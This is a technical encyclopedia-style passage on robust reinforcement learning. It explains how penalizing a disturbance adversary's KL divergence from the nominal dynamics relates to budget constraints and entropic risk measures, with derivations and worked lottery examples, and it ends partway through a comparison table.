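# Penalizing a disturbance adversary for its divergence from nominal dynamics in robust reinforcement learning

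## Robust reinforcement learning, disturbance budgets and disturbance penalties

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that looks for decision rules that keep working when the environment differs from the training environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect more reward. A common way to make the learned behaviour robust is to add an adversary, which changes how the simulated world responds so that the agent does badly. An unrestricted adversary would defeat every agent, so its changes must be constrained. Most methods set a fixed limit, or budget, on how much it can change. The alternative is to let it change almost anything but penalize it for every unit of change, so that it disturbs the world only where the damage to the agent outweighs the penalty.

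### Markov decision processes and the nominal model

Researchers usually state these problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as follows. At each time step, the agent observes the system's state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r, and the system moves to a next state s′. The transition kernel P, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. Earlier states and actions don't affect those probabilities. A policy π is the agent's rule for picking actions. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The policy's return is the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

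The value function V(s) is the expected return of the policy starting from state s. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, s′. An agent choosing an action or an adversary choosing a disturbance at a single step can therefore use V(s′) to account for all later rewards.

In a single transition, for example, an action might lead to a next state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a failure state worth 0 with probability 0.1. The expected value is then 9.

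Those probabilities come from a nominal model, the dynamics that the designer starts from, which is either the simulator itself or a model fitted to data. This model is never exactly right. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) give the example of a factory that replaces a robot arm with one whose specifications don't quite match, so the old policy has to do the job under dynamics that it wasn't trained on. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) point out that small errors can also build up over many steps into catastrophic failures. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) add that a state that the agent almost never reaches in the simulator may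 become common after deployment, and the agent then has to act well there with very little experience of it.

### The game with a budget

The standard remedy is to choose the policy with the best worst case. The designer writes down a set U of plausible transition kernels and solves

max over π, min over P̂ in U, of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the expectation runs over trajectories under the policy π and the adversary's kernel P̂. Grand-Clément describes this as a zero-sum game against an opponent that the literature often calls Nature. The policy comes first and the adversary responds to it.

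The set U is usually a ball around the nominal model, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the measure of distance. For one state and action,

KL(P̂‖P) = Σ P̂(s′) log( P̂(s′) / P(s′) ),

which is the expected log ratio of the two distributions when the adversary's distribution generates the outcomes. In the example, raising the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2 costs 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero if the adversary changes nothing. It is infinite if the adversary puts any probability on an outcome that the nominal model rules out, so a KL adversary can make bad luck more common but cannot invent a new kind of accident.

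Kim and Sreenath place such a ball of radius ε around every transition separately, so the adversary can pick its worst distribution at each state and action regardless of what it picks elsewhere. This property, called rectangularity, is useful computationally because, as Grand-Clément proves, without some such structure even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. But it also lets the worst case occur at every state and action at once, and Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that it can yield overly conservative policies.

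In robotics, the budget is often physical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a 2017 method in which the adversary is a second trained policy that applies torques or pushes to the robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) includes a version in which the budget is a cap on force, and the training program clips each component of the adversary's action to the permitted size.

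### What goes wrong with budgets

An adversary with a budget has no reason to save any of it, so it uses the full amount wherever doing so lowers the expected value at all. In the example, a budget of ε = 0.044 lets it raise the failure probability to 0.2, which lowers the expected value from 9 to 8. If the worse state were worth 9.9 instead of 0, the outcome would matter very little, but the adversary would still raise the failure probability to 0.2.

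The designer also has to fix ε beforehand. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, observe that ε has no intuitive link to the semantic properties of the problem. It is hard to say, for example, whether a worn gearbox is 0.05 or 0.5 away from a new one. The right ε also depends on how far the real world will differ from the nominal dynamics. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test of this on a simulated one-legged hopper, with budgets from 1 to 50 and three levels of noise at test time. A small budget was enough at the lowest noise level, but at the highest, a budget of 1 did poorly and budgets of 20 or 50 restored performance. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) reports similar results with total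 variation distance, which measures how much probability the adversary moves. Policies with a very small radius overfitted the unperturbed simulator, and radii of about 0.4 to 0.6 worked best under moderate perturbations.

Too large a budget causes a different problem, because past a certain point the nominal probabilities stop mattering. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) places this point at the logarithm of one over the smallest transition probability, where the problem reduces to a worst-path problem. For the example, this is log 10, or about 2.3. With that budget the adversary can make failure certain, so a transition with a 10% chance of failure becomes as bad as one with a 90% chance.

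A badly sized budget can produce a worse policy than having no budget. Satheesh and colleagues trained simulated robots with a high fixed KL budget and compared them with PPO, a standard algorithm with no robustness mechanism. They then randomly rescaled the physics parameters by up to ±10%. The robust policy scored 477 on the Walker2d robot, against 1,625 for plain PPO, and 529 on Hopper, against 1,083. Plain PPO stayed ahead on both robots even when the parameters could change by 50%, the sort of shift that robust training is meant to handle. On HalfCheetah the robust policy scored slightly higher, but with only five training runs per method the intervals overlap heavily. The comparison is somewhat unfair to budgets, since Satheesh and colleagues included the high fixed budget to show what goes wrong.

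One response is to start with a small budget and increase it as the agent improves. Satheesh and colleagues do this with ε, and the force cap in the bounded-rationality work likewise starts near zero so that the adversary can't overwhelm an untrained agent. Such a schedule helps training, but someone still has to choose the final budget.

One advantage of budgets is that the size of the set U can have a statistical meaning if the designer builds U from data. Grand-Clément shows that when U contains the true dynamics with probability 95%, for example, the policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with at least that probability. This is a good reason to use a budget when there is plenty of data on every transition. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, recommend the penalty when the designer has no such set, only a simulator and a vague worry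 that it is wrong.

### The game with a penalty

The penalized robust problem drops the set U. The adversary may choose any kernel, and it may choose a new one at every step, but each departure from the nominal model adds to the quantity that it is trying to make small:

max over π, min over all P̂, of E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + γλ KL(P̂ₜ‖P) ) ].

Here KL(P̂ₜ‖P) is the divergence between the two distributions over next states at the current state and action, and λ is the penalty weight. The penalty carries an extra γ because a distortion at step t affects the next state, whose value the agent also discounts by γ. In any single transition, the adversary therefore minimizes the expected value of the next state plus λ times the divergence.

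The table works this out for the example with λ = 10.

| Failure probability | KL divergence | Expected value | Expected value plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nominal) | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 8 | 8.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 7 | 8.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 5 | 10.11 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 0 | 23.03 |

The adversary minimizes the total in the last column. Raising the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the expected value by a full point and adds a penalty of only 0.44. Raising it to 0.5 would lower the expected value by four points in all, but the penalty would be more than five. The total is lowest, at 8.41, when the failure probability is about 0.23, so the adversary stops there without being forced to.

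When the two states differ little in value, the penalized adversary barely changes the failure probability. If the worse state were worth 9.9, it would raise that probability from 0.1 to about 0.101, whereas the adversary with a budget raised it to 0.2. The result also depends heavily on λ. In the original example, the penalized adversary raises the failure probability only to 0.109 at λ = 100, but makes failure nearly certain at λ = 1. As λ goes to infinity, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on the nominal model.

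Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a general function of the two distributions, so the budgeted problem is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it. They also show that the adversary gains nothing from being allowed to vary its kernel over time. A fixed worst-case kernel and a fixed deterministic policy solve the game. With the KL penalty, the problem is equivalent to a risk-sensitive one with no adversary.

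The designer still has to choose λ in advance, but λ is measured in return per unit of divergence, so it is at least related to the scale of the rewards.

### Origins in control, economics and operations research

The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) studied how to control noisy linear systems by optimizing the expected exponential of a quadratic cost instead of the expected cost. The amount of noise then affects the best controller, which it does not in the ordinary quadratic problem. Jacobson showed that the resulting controllers are the same as those that solve a cooperative game and a noncooperative game. The adversary discussed here derives from the noncooperative game. Peter Whittle developed the subject further in the 1980s under the name risk-sensitive control.

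Economists came to the penalty through doubts about their own models. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced multiplier preferences in 2001, and *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) gives a compact account of them. A decision maker has a benchmark model of the economy, fears that it is wrong, and evaluates each plan under the worst alternative, with a KL penalty on the distance from the benchmark. The recursion is the penalized problem above in different notation. Hansen and Sargent's framework also has a budgeted version, constraint preferences, but its budget covers the total discounted divergence over the whole future, while the balls used in reinforcement learning give the adversary a new budget at every step.

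Tomasz Strzalecki gave axioms for multiplier preferences in 2011 and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, singled out KL as the only penalty that satisfies a natural invariance axiom. Christensen estimated such a model on economic data. The worst-case model shifted probability towards low consumption growth, and its lower tail was much fatter in bad economic states than in good ones, so the imagined adversary's influence varied with the state of the economy.

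The term "soft" comes from operations research, where Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown (2010) proposed *A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity*. Their model lets the guaranteed level of protection vary smoothly across the uncertainty set, while standard robust optimization gives one guarantee for the whole set. They tested it on asset allocation with 25 years of market data. In every case they explored, softening the requirement raised the expected return on new data and made the downside only a little worse.

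The reinforcement-learning versions date from 2023. He et al. trace them to Yang et al., who assumed a simulator that the learner can query at any state and action, and to Zhang et al., who used a fixed dataset and a KL penalty. In 2024, Panaganti et al. extended the fixed-dataset version to other divergences. He et al. study an agent that has to gather its own data by acting in the training environment.

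### Names and symbols

The problem has many names because many fields arrived at it. For the version with a disturbance penalty, He et al. list penalized robust MDP, soft robust MDP and robust φ-regularized MDP, and use regularized robust MDP (RRMDP). The version with a disturbance budget is called robust MDP, distributionally robust MDP or constrained robust MDP.

The papers use conflicting symbols for the penalty weight, which is λ here. He and colleagues call it β. In Zhang and colleagues, the penalty is KL divided by β, so their β is 1/λ, the risk aversion. A large β therefore means a strong adversary in Zhang and colleagues but a weak one in He and colleagues. Christensen writes θ for the penalty weight and uses β for the discount factor. Checking these definitions first avoids errors when copying a recommended value from one paper into another's code.

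Related work also uses "regularized" in other senses. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), a regularized MDP penalizes the agent's policy, which protects against uncertain rewards when the dynamics are known. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) addresses attacks that alter the policy's observations but not the dynamics.

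"Soft-robust" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because an older use in reinforcement learning involves no penalty. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018) fixes a probability distribution over the models in the uncertainty set and maximizes the average return across them, so no adversary reacts to the policy. If three models put the failure probability of the example at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, a worst-case method uses a value of 5, while an equally weighted average gives about 7.3.

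Mankowitz and colleagues compared robust and soft-robust agents. They gave each agent three variants of each simulated task, such as three pole lengths for balancing a pole on a cart. The agent acted only in the nominal simulator, but when it updated its value estimates it computed the next state under all three variants. The robust agent used the lowest of the three resulting values, and the soft-robust agent used their average. In tests on variants that neither had seen, with pole lengths of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 metres in the cart task, the robust agent beat the ordinary agent in all nine simulated domains. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary agent in all but the Cheetah domain, and it did not overtake the robust agent. Robustness also changed how the agents moved in the walking task, where the robust agent learned to drag one leg while the ordinary agent walked with a regular gait.

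## Why a KL penalty is the same as a risk-sensitive objective

With a KL penalty, the adversary's minimization at each transition has an exact solution, so a program can compute the worst case from the nominal model alone, without a search. The resulting objective is of a kind that Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied for MDPs in 1972, for a decision maker who trusts the model but dislikes risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, a 2023 survey, credits Coraluppi and Marcus with connecting the objective to a worst-case criterion for finite MDPs in 1999.

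### The one-step identity

Fix one state and one action. Let P be the nominal distribution over next states, V the value of each next state and Q any distribution that the adversary might choose. Then

min over Q of { E_Q[V] + λ KL(Q‖P) } = −λ log E_P[ exp(−V/λ) ].

The right-hand side is the entropic risk value of V. It contains no adversary and no minimization, only an expectation under the nominal model.

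The proof takes a few lines. Write Z for E_P[exp(−V/λ)], and define a new distribution

Q*(s′) = P(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives log P(s′) = log Q*(s′) + V(s′)/λ + log Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(Q‖P) gives

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − E_Q[V]/λ − log Z.

Now multiply by λ and add E_Q[V] to both sides:

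E_Q[V] + λ KL(Q‖P) = −λ log Z + λ KL(Q‖Q*).

The adversary controls only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is Q = Q*, which leaves −λ log Z.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) calls this result the Donsker-Varadhan or Gibbs variational formula. *Jacobi-like relative value iteration algorithms for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (2026) gives a version for any bounded function on a general space, so the identity also covers continuous states. The optimum is again unique.

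The last line of the proof also gives the error from an imperfect adversary. If the adversary plays some Q other than Q*, the total exceeds the true minimum by exactly λ KL(Q‖Q*), so a badly trained adversary makes a policy look more robust than it is. In the lottery with λ = 10, an adversary that sets the failure probability to 0.5 reaches a total of 10.11, while the true minimum is 8.41. The gap of 1.69 is 10 times the KL divergence of Q from Q*.

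### Exponential tilting and the lottery

Researchers call the step from P to Q* exponential tilting. It multiplies each probability by exp(−V/λ) and rescales, so bad outcomes become more likely and good ones less likely. If two next states differ in value by Δ, tilting multiplies the odds of the worse one against the better one by exp(Δ/λ), so a difference of about 0.69λ doubles the odds.

For the lottery with λ = 5, the gap of 10 multiplies the odds of failure by e², or about 7.4. This raises them from 1:9 to roughly 0.82:1, which is a failure probability of 0.451. The expectation inside the logarithm is 0.9 × e⁻² + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2218, and −5 log 0.2218 = 7.53.

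The two sides of the identity agree. With a failure probability of 0.451, the expected value is 5.49. The divergence is 0.451 log(0.451/0.1) + 0.549 log(0.549/0.9) = 0.408, so the adversary's penalty is 2.04. Adding this to the expected value gives 7.53 again.

| λ | Failure probability | Expected value under the adversary | KL divergence | Penalty | Entropic risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
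| 20 | 0.155 | 8.45 | 0.015 | 0.29 | 8.74 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 7.68 | 0.073 | 0.73 | 8.41 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 5.49 | 0.408 | 2.04 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.00 | 2.298 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The bottom row shows why the entropic risk value is a poor forecast of performance. At λ = 1 the adversary makes failure almost certain, so the agent's expected return is close to zero. The value of 2.30 consists almost entirely of the adversary's penalty, which the agent never receives.

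What the number does provide is a bound. Since the entropic risk value is a minimum over all Q, every Q satisfies

E_Q[V] ≥ −λ log E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λ KL(Q‖P).

Suppose the designer used λ = 10 and the real failure probability is 0.3, a divergence of 0.154 from the nominal model. The bound guarantees an expected value of at least 8.41 − 1.54 = 6.88, and the true expected value is 7. The bound holds for any amount of model error, so the designer does not have to specify the amount beforehand. But the guaranteed value falls as the error grows, and for large errors it may be too low to be useful.

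### Mean, variance and the worst outcome

For large λ the entropic risk value is close to the mean minus a charge for variance. The logarithm of E[exp(tV)] has the standard expansion t E[V] + t² Var(V)/2 + t³ κ₃/6 + …, where κ₃ is the third central moment, E[(V − E[V])³]. Setting t = −1/λ and multiplying by −λ gives

−λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] = E[V] − Var(V)/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) − …

The variance thus measures how quickly the value starts to fall as risk aversion rises from zero, an interpretation given in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025). *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off between mean and variance for continuous-time control.

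The lottery has a variance of 9, so the two-term approximation is 9 − 4.5/λ. At λ = 20 it gives 8.78, close to the true 8.74. At λ = 5 it gives 8.10 against a true 7.53, and at λ = 1 it gives 4.50 against 2.30. The approximation is too high here because the lottery has a rare bad outcome, which makes κ₃ negative (−72). The two terms are exact only for a normal distribution, whose higher terms are all zero.

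*Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) gives the limits of the entropic risk value. It tends to the mean as λ goes to infinity, and to the worst outcome with positive probability under the nominal model as λ goes to zero. How small λ must be for the value to get close to that worst outcome depends on the outcome's probability, because making an outcome of probability p certain adds a penalty of λ log(1/p). This penalty is 2.3λ for the lottery and 13.8λ for a one-in-a-million failure.

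If the nominal transition is deterministic, there is no variance to penalize, and the entropic risk value equals V(s′) for every λ. A KL penalty on next states therefore adds no robustness in a deterministic simulator, and the designer has to add noise or measure the divergence on something other than next states.

### Distrust of the model and dislike of risk

Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, derive the entropic risk value without an adversary. They start from an agent whose utility for an amount x is λ(1 − exp(−x/λ)). This curve flattens as x grows, so a loss lowers the agent's utility more than a gain of the same size raises it. The certain amount that gives this agent the same expected utility as a gamble with payoff V is −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)].

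At λ = 5, an agent that fully believes the stated odds would be indifferent between the lottery and a certain 7.53, so it would take a certain 8 over the lottery. At λ = 10, the lottery is worth 8.41 to it, so it would keep the lottery. The switch comes at about λ = 6.6. A risk-neutral agent with a penalized adversary would make the same choice in every case, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart by their choices.

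This is a drawback for someone who only wants protection against model error, because the agent also becomes cautious about noise that the nominal model describes correctly. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 14 states arranged in a ring, where the agent moves left, moves right or stays, and sometimes lands one step off target. The ring has a risky zone with the largest reward, a medium zone and a safe zone. When the agent misses its target 2% of the time and λ = 10, the best policy is to go to the risky zone and stay there. With λ lowered to 1, the best policy is to go to the medium zone. If λ stays at 1 and the miss rate rises to 30%, the best policy is to go to the safe zone, even though the model is no less accurate than before.

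The entropic risk value also depends on the units of reward. Hau and colleagues point out that a decision maker who uses it may prefer one gamble when profits are in dollars and another when the same profits are in cents. In the choice between the lottery and a certain 8 at λ = 5, dividing all values by 10 makes the lottery worth 0.89 and the certain amount 0.8, so the agent now chooses the lottery. Dividing λ by 10 as well restores the original choice. The need to rescale λ is easy to miss because training code often rescales rewards automatically.

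### The penalized Bellman equation

In an MDP, V is itself unknown. The Bellman equation defines the value of each state through the values of its possible next states. In the penalized problem, the entropic risk value replaces the expectation in that equation:

V*(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − γλ log E[ exp(−V*(s′)/λ) ] },

where s′ comes from the nominal kernel P(·|s, a). *Dynamic Programming* (2024), a textbook, makes the same substitution in a model of robust control and arrives at what economists call risk-sensitive preferences.

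The equation, which has V* on both sides, has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different guesses for V* brings them closer together. Proving the contraction takes only two properties of the entropic risk value. Raising the value of some next states never lowers it, and adding a constant d to the value of every next state raises it by exactly d.

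Suppose two guesses V and V′ differ by at most d in any state. Then V′ is at most V + d everywhere, so the entropic risk value of V′ is at most that of V plus d. The same holds with V and V′ swapped, so the two entropic risk values differ by at most d. Multiplying by the discount factor γ reduces this bound to γd, and taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) relies on this property to compute the optimal values, starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. With γ = 0.99, 500 repetitions cut the initial error to less than 1%. The rate doesn't depend on λ, so when the nominal model is known, a strong adversary requires no more repetitions than a weak one. Learning from samples, however, takes many samples when λ is small.

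The equation also shows why the agent doesn't need to remember earlier states, track time or randomize its actions. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the time or on earlier states, so the best action on one visit to a state is best on every visit. Choosing at random between actions yields an average of their values, which can't exceed the value of the best one. The adversary's best response to a given state and action is also the same on every visit, since it tilts the same nominal probabilities by the same V*.

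Zhang and colleagues then prove by induction on the number of steps that V* is the value of the full game, in which both players may condition on everything that has happened. Suppose the equation gives the right value for a game with h steps. For h + 1 steps, they get an upper bound by letting the agent choose its later policy after it sees the adversary's first move, which can only help the agent. They get a lower bound by committing the agent to the policy that is optimal in the h-step game. Both bounds equal the result of applying the Bellman equation once more, so that result is the value of the longer game.

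### Every convex risk measure has a penalty

The match between penalties and attitudes to risk goes beyond KL. A risk measure σ assigns a number to an uncertain value V, with higher numbers for worse prospects. It is convex if it satisfies three conditions:

- If V is at least as high as V′ in every state, σ(V) is no higher than σ(V′).
- Adding a certain amount m to V lowers the risk by exactly m.
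- The risk of a blend of two prospects is no higher than the same blend of their risks, so diversifying never hurts.

A classical theorem by Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied states that σ satisfies these conditions exactly when some penalty function D exists with

−σ(V) = min over Q of { E_Q[V] + D(Q) }.

The theorem also gives the penalty D(Q) as the largest amount, over all V, by which −σ(V) exceeds E_Q[V]. For the entropic risk value, this penalty is λ KL(Q‖P).

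Zhang and colleagues extend the theorem to MDPs. If the penalty and the risk measure match in this way at every state and action, the penalized robust problem and the risk-sensitive problem have the same value function for each stationary policy and the same optimal value function. The contraction argument also applies, since it uses only the first two conditions.

Budgets, whose penalty is either zero or infinite, also have matching risk measures, including two familiar ones. Osogami's 2012 paper *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* showed that conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst chosen fraction of outcomes, corresponds to an adversary that may multiply any probability by at most a fixed factor. Hau and colleagues describe entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) as the worst expected value within a KL ball, so it is the one-step objective of a KL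 budget. The table applies each measure to the lottery.

| Penalty on Q | Matching measure | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite unless Q = P | Mean | 9 |
| 10 × KL | Entropic risk value, λ = 10 | 8.41 |
| Zero if KL is at most 0.044, otherwise infinite | EVaR | 8 |
| Zero if no probability grows more than fivefold, otherwise infinite | CVaR of the worst 20% | 5 |
| Zero for any Q on outcomes that P allows | Worst possible outcome | 0 |

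The theorem also rules out some objectives, such as the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which approximates the entropic risk value for large λ. At λ = 0.4, the formula 9 − 4.5/λ gives the lottery a value of −2.25, although the lottery never pays less than 0. This violates the first condition, so no penalty can reproduce the objective, and a policy trained on it is not optimal against any adversary of this type.

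### Where discounting breaks the match

The Bellman equation above applies the entropic risk value at every transition, which the literature calls the recursive, nested or iterated formulation. Much of the older work on risk applies it once, to the total return R:

−λ log E[ exp(−R/λ) ].

This is the static formulation, and maximizing it is the same as maximizing the expected exponential utility of the return.

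The two formulations are equivalent when the horizon is finite and there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so a program can compute the expectation exactly, one transition at a time, starting from the last. Osogami used this factorization to prove that minimizing the expected exponential of total cost is equivalent to a robust MDP with a KL penalty. The formulas in Osogami's paper multiply the divergence by the risk-aversion parameter, but the identity requires dividing by it, so they need correcting before anyone implements them.

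Discounting breaks the agreement because it rescales future returns, much as switching from dollars to cents does. Hau and colleagues show that moving a discount factor γ outside the entropic risk value changes the penalty weight inside from λ to λ/γ. After t steps the weight has grown to λ/γᵗ, so an agent with a static objective becomes steadily less averse to risk.

Applying the one-step identity to whole trajectories shows what this means for the adversary. The KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. For a fixed deterministic policy, the static objective therefore equals

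min over P̂, of E[ Σₜ ( γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ KL(P̂ₜ‖P) ) ].

The penalized robust problem multiplies the divergence at step t by γᵗ⁺¹, whereas here the divergence is not discounted. The adversary's late interference is therefore penalized in full, even though discounting has shrunk the rewards it can destroy. Zhang and colleagues considered it unclear whether exponential utility has a robustness interpretation when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted. This formula gives one, at least for a given deterministic policy.

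An agent can choose differently under the two formulations. Suppose λ = 5, γ = 0.9 and the agent must choose between the lottery and a guaranteed 8, with no other randomness in its return. Under the recursive formulation, the lottery is worth 7.53 whenever the choice comes up, so the agent always takes the 8. Under the static formulation, the effective weight is 5/0.9ᵗ if the outcome is discounted t times. The agent prefers the lottery once this weight exceeds about 6.6, so it takes the 8 for t up to 2 and the lottery from t = 3.

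The best static policy here depends on the time step. It is also inconsistent over time, a problem that Mortensen and Talebi mention for static objectives in general. At the start, the agent plans to accept the lottery at t = 3, but if it reaches that point and solves the problem again with λ = 5, it refuses.

Hau and colleagues prove that an optimal static policy can be deterministic and needs only the current state and the time. They use the ordinary risk-neutral policy after T steps, when the agent has almost no risk aversion left, and compute the earlier steps backwards from there. The error shrinks in proportion to γ²ᵀ. Discounting causes this dependence on time, which an infinite horizon alone would not. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) shows that a stationary policy is optimal for the entropic risk of the undiscounted total reward,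 provided the process eventually ends.

The recursive value depends on when uncertainty resolves, even when the distribution of the return stays the same. Suppose that after two transitions the agent receives 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, again with λ = 5 and γ = 0.9. The recursive value is 6.26 if the first transition settles the outcome and 6.10 if the second does, while the static value is 6.40 in both cases. In the game, the adversary's penalty for interfering at the second transition is smaller because it is discounted twice.

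Hau and colleagues regard this as a serious drawback and tested it on five small problems, including machine replacement, inventory management and a swimmer in a river. They computed policies with the static and recursive formulations at λ = 2 and scored them by the EVaR of the total return at the 90% level. The static policy scored higher than the recursive one on four problems and tied on the fifth. The recursive policy also scored lower than the risk-neutral policy on four of the five. On one inventory problem, the scores were 50.7 for the static policy, 40.6 for the risk-neutral one and 24.9 for the recursive one.

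These results provide little evidence about robustness to wrong dynamics, because the test environment was identical to the nominal model and the score was itself a static risk measure. However, with λ = 2 the recursive policy was far too cautious for someone who trusts the model. Mortensen and Talebi treat the two formulations as separate modelling choices. A static objective is easier to interpret but may let the agent enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays acceptable, while a recursive one discourages entering them at every step. The recursive formulation is the natural choice for a designer who worries about errors in the dynamics and wants a stationary policy, while the static one suits a designer who trusts the simulator and cares about the spread of total returns.

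### Random policies and the Markov risk measure

The recursive formulation has two versions, which differ when the policy chooses actions at random. Zhang and colleagues apply the entropic risk value to each action's transition separately and then average the actions' values. The older Markov risk measure, which Andrzej Ruszczyński introduced in 2010, first mixes the transitions of all the actions and then applies the risk measure to the mixture, so the agent's own random choice of action also counts as a source of risk.

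Zhang and colleagues' version and the Markov risk measure give different values for a policy that flips a fair coin between an action that always leads to a state worth 10 and another that always leads to a state worth 0. Under the first, the policy is worth 5 for any λ, because neither transition is uncertain. Under the second, with λ = 5, it is worth −5 log(0.5 e⁻² + 0.5), or 2.83. In the game, the adversary in the first version moves after the coin has landed, while in the second it can also bias the coin by incurring a penalty. The adversary's options in the second version therefore depend on the agent's policy, which is not normally the case in robust MDPs.

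The two versions are identical for deterministic policies. With the entropic risk value, they also have the same optimal value, because mixing actions never beats the best single action in either version. The distinction matters when the designer adds a bonus for random behaviour, as many reinforcement-learning algorithms do to encourage exploration, because the optimal policy may then be random and may differ between the two versions. Zhang and colleagues prefer their version partly because its one-step value is linear in the policy's action probabilities. They use this linearity to prove that exact gradient ascent on those probabilities reaches the global optimum if the policy keeps visiting every state. This guarantee can fail for the Markov risk measure.

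## When a penalty and a budget give the same policy

A budget limits how far the adversary can diverge from the nominal dynamics. A standard technique in optimization replaces such a constraint with a penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. With the right multiplier, the adversary diverges as far as it would have under the constraint. The penalty weight λ is such a multiplier, so on a single transition every budget has a weight that reproduces it. Over many transitions, a fixed weight and a fixed budget differ, because the same budget at every step corresponds to a different weight at each step.

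### The price behind a one-step budget

For one state and action, the worst case within a KL ball of radius ε is

min over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε, of E_Q[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−V/λ)] − λε }.

The right-hand side is the maximum over λ of the penalized value minus λε. Kim and Sreenath write the same formula with η = 1/λ.

For any Q in the ball and any λ, adding λ(KL(Q‖P) − ε) to E_Q[V] cannot increase it, because KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε. By the one-step identity, the sum is at least the entropic risk value minus λε. The right-hand side therefore never exceeds the left.

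As λ decreases from infinity, the divergence of the tilted distribution Q* rises continuously from zero and reaches the budget ε at some λ. At that λ, Q* lies in the ball and its expected value is the entropic risk value minus λε, so the two sides are equal. If the budget is so large that the divergence stays below ε for every positive λ, the adversary makes the worst outcome certain, which is the case λ = 0.

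In the lottery, a budget of 0.044 let the adversary raise the failure probability to 0.2 and lower the expected value to 8. The matching penalty weight is about 12.3. The entropic risk value at that weight is 8.55, and subtracting 12.3 × 0.044 gives 8. The weight is also the rate at which the worst-case expected value falls as the budget grows, so another 0.01 of divergence would lower that value by about 0.12.

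Any other weight gives a number below 8, such as 7.97 at λ = 10 or 7.85 at λ = 20. Using a slightly wrong weight therefore underestimates the worst-case value only slightly, because the curve is flat near its maximum. Finding the exact weight at every step is slow, so Kim and Sreenath rely on this flatness and train a neural network to predict 1/λ from the current state and action. They prove that the resulting error in the value grows only with the square of the prediction error.

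A per-step budget is thus a penalized problem that resets the weight at every state and action.

### What a constant weight changes

Tilting multiplies the odds of failure by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the value gap and λ is the penalty weight. If Δ is ten times smaller, λ must also be ten times smaller for the adversary to reach the same failure probability. Unlike a constant weight, a per-step budget reduces λ by exactly that factor.

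The table compares the usual lottery with one that is worth 1 or 0 at the same odds. The value to the agent includes the adversary's penalty where there is one.

| Lottery | Limit on the adversary | Matching λ | Divergence | Failure probability | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0 | Penalty, λ = 5 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 7.53 |
| 1 or 0 | Penalty, λ = 5 | 5 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
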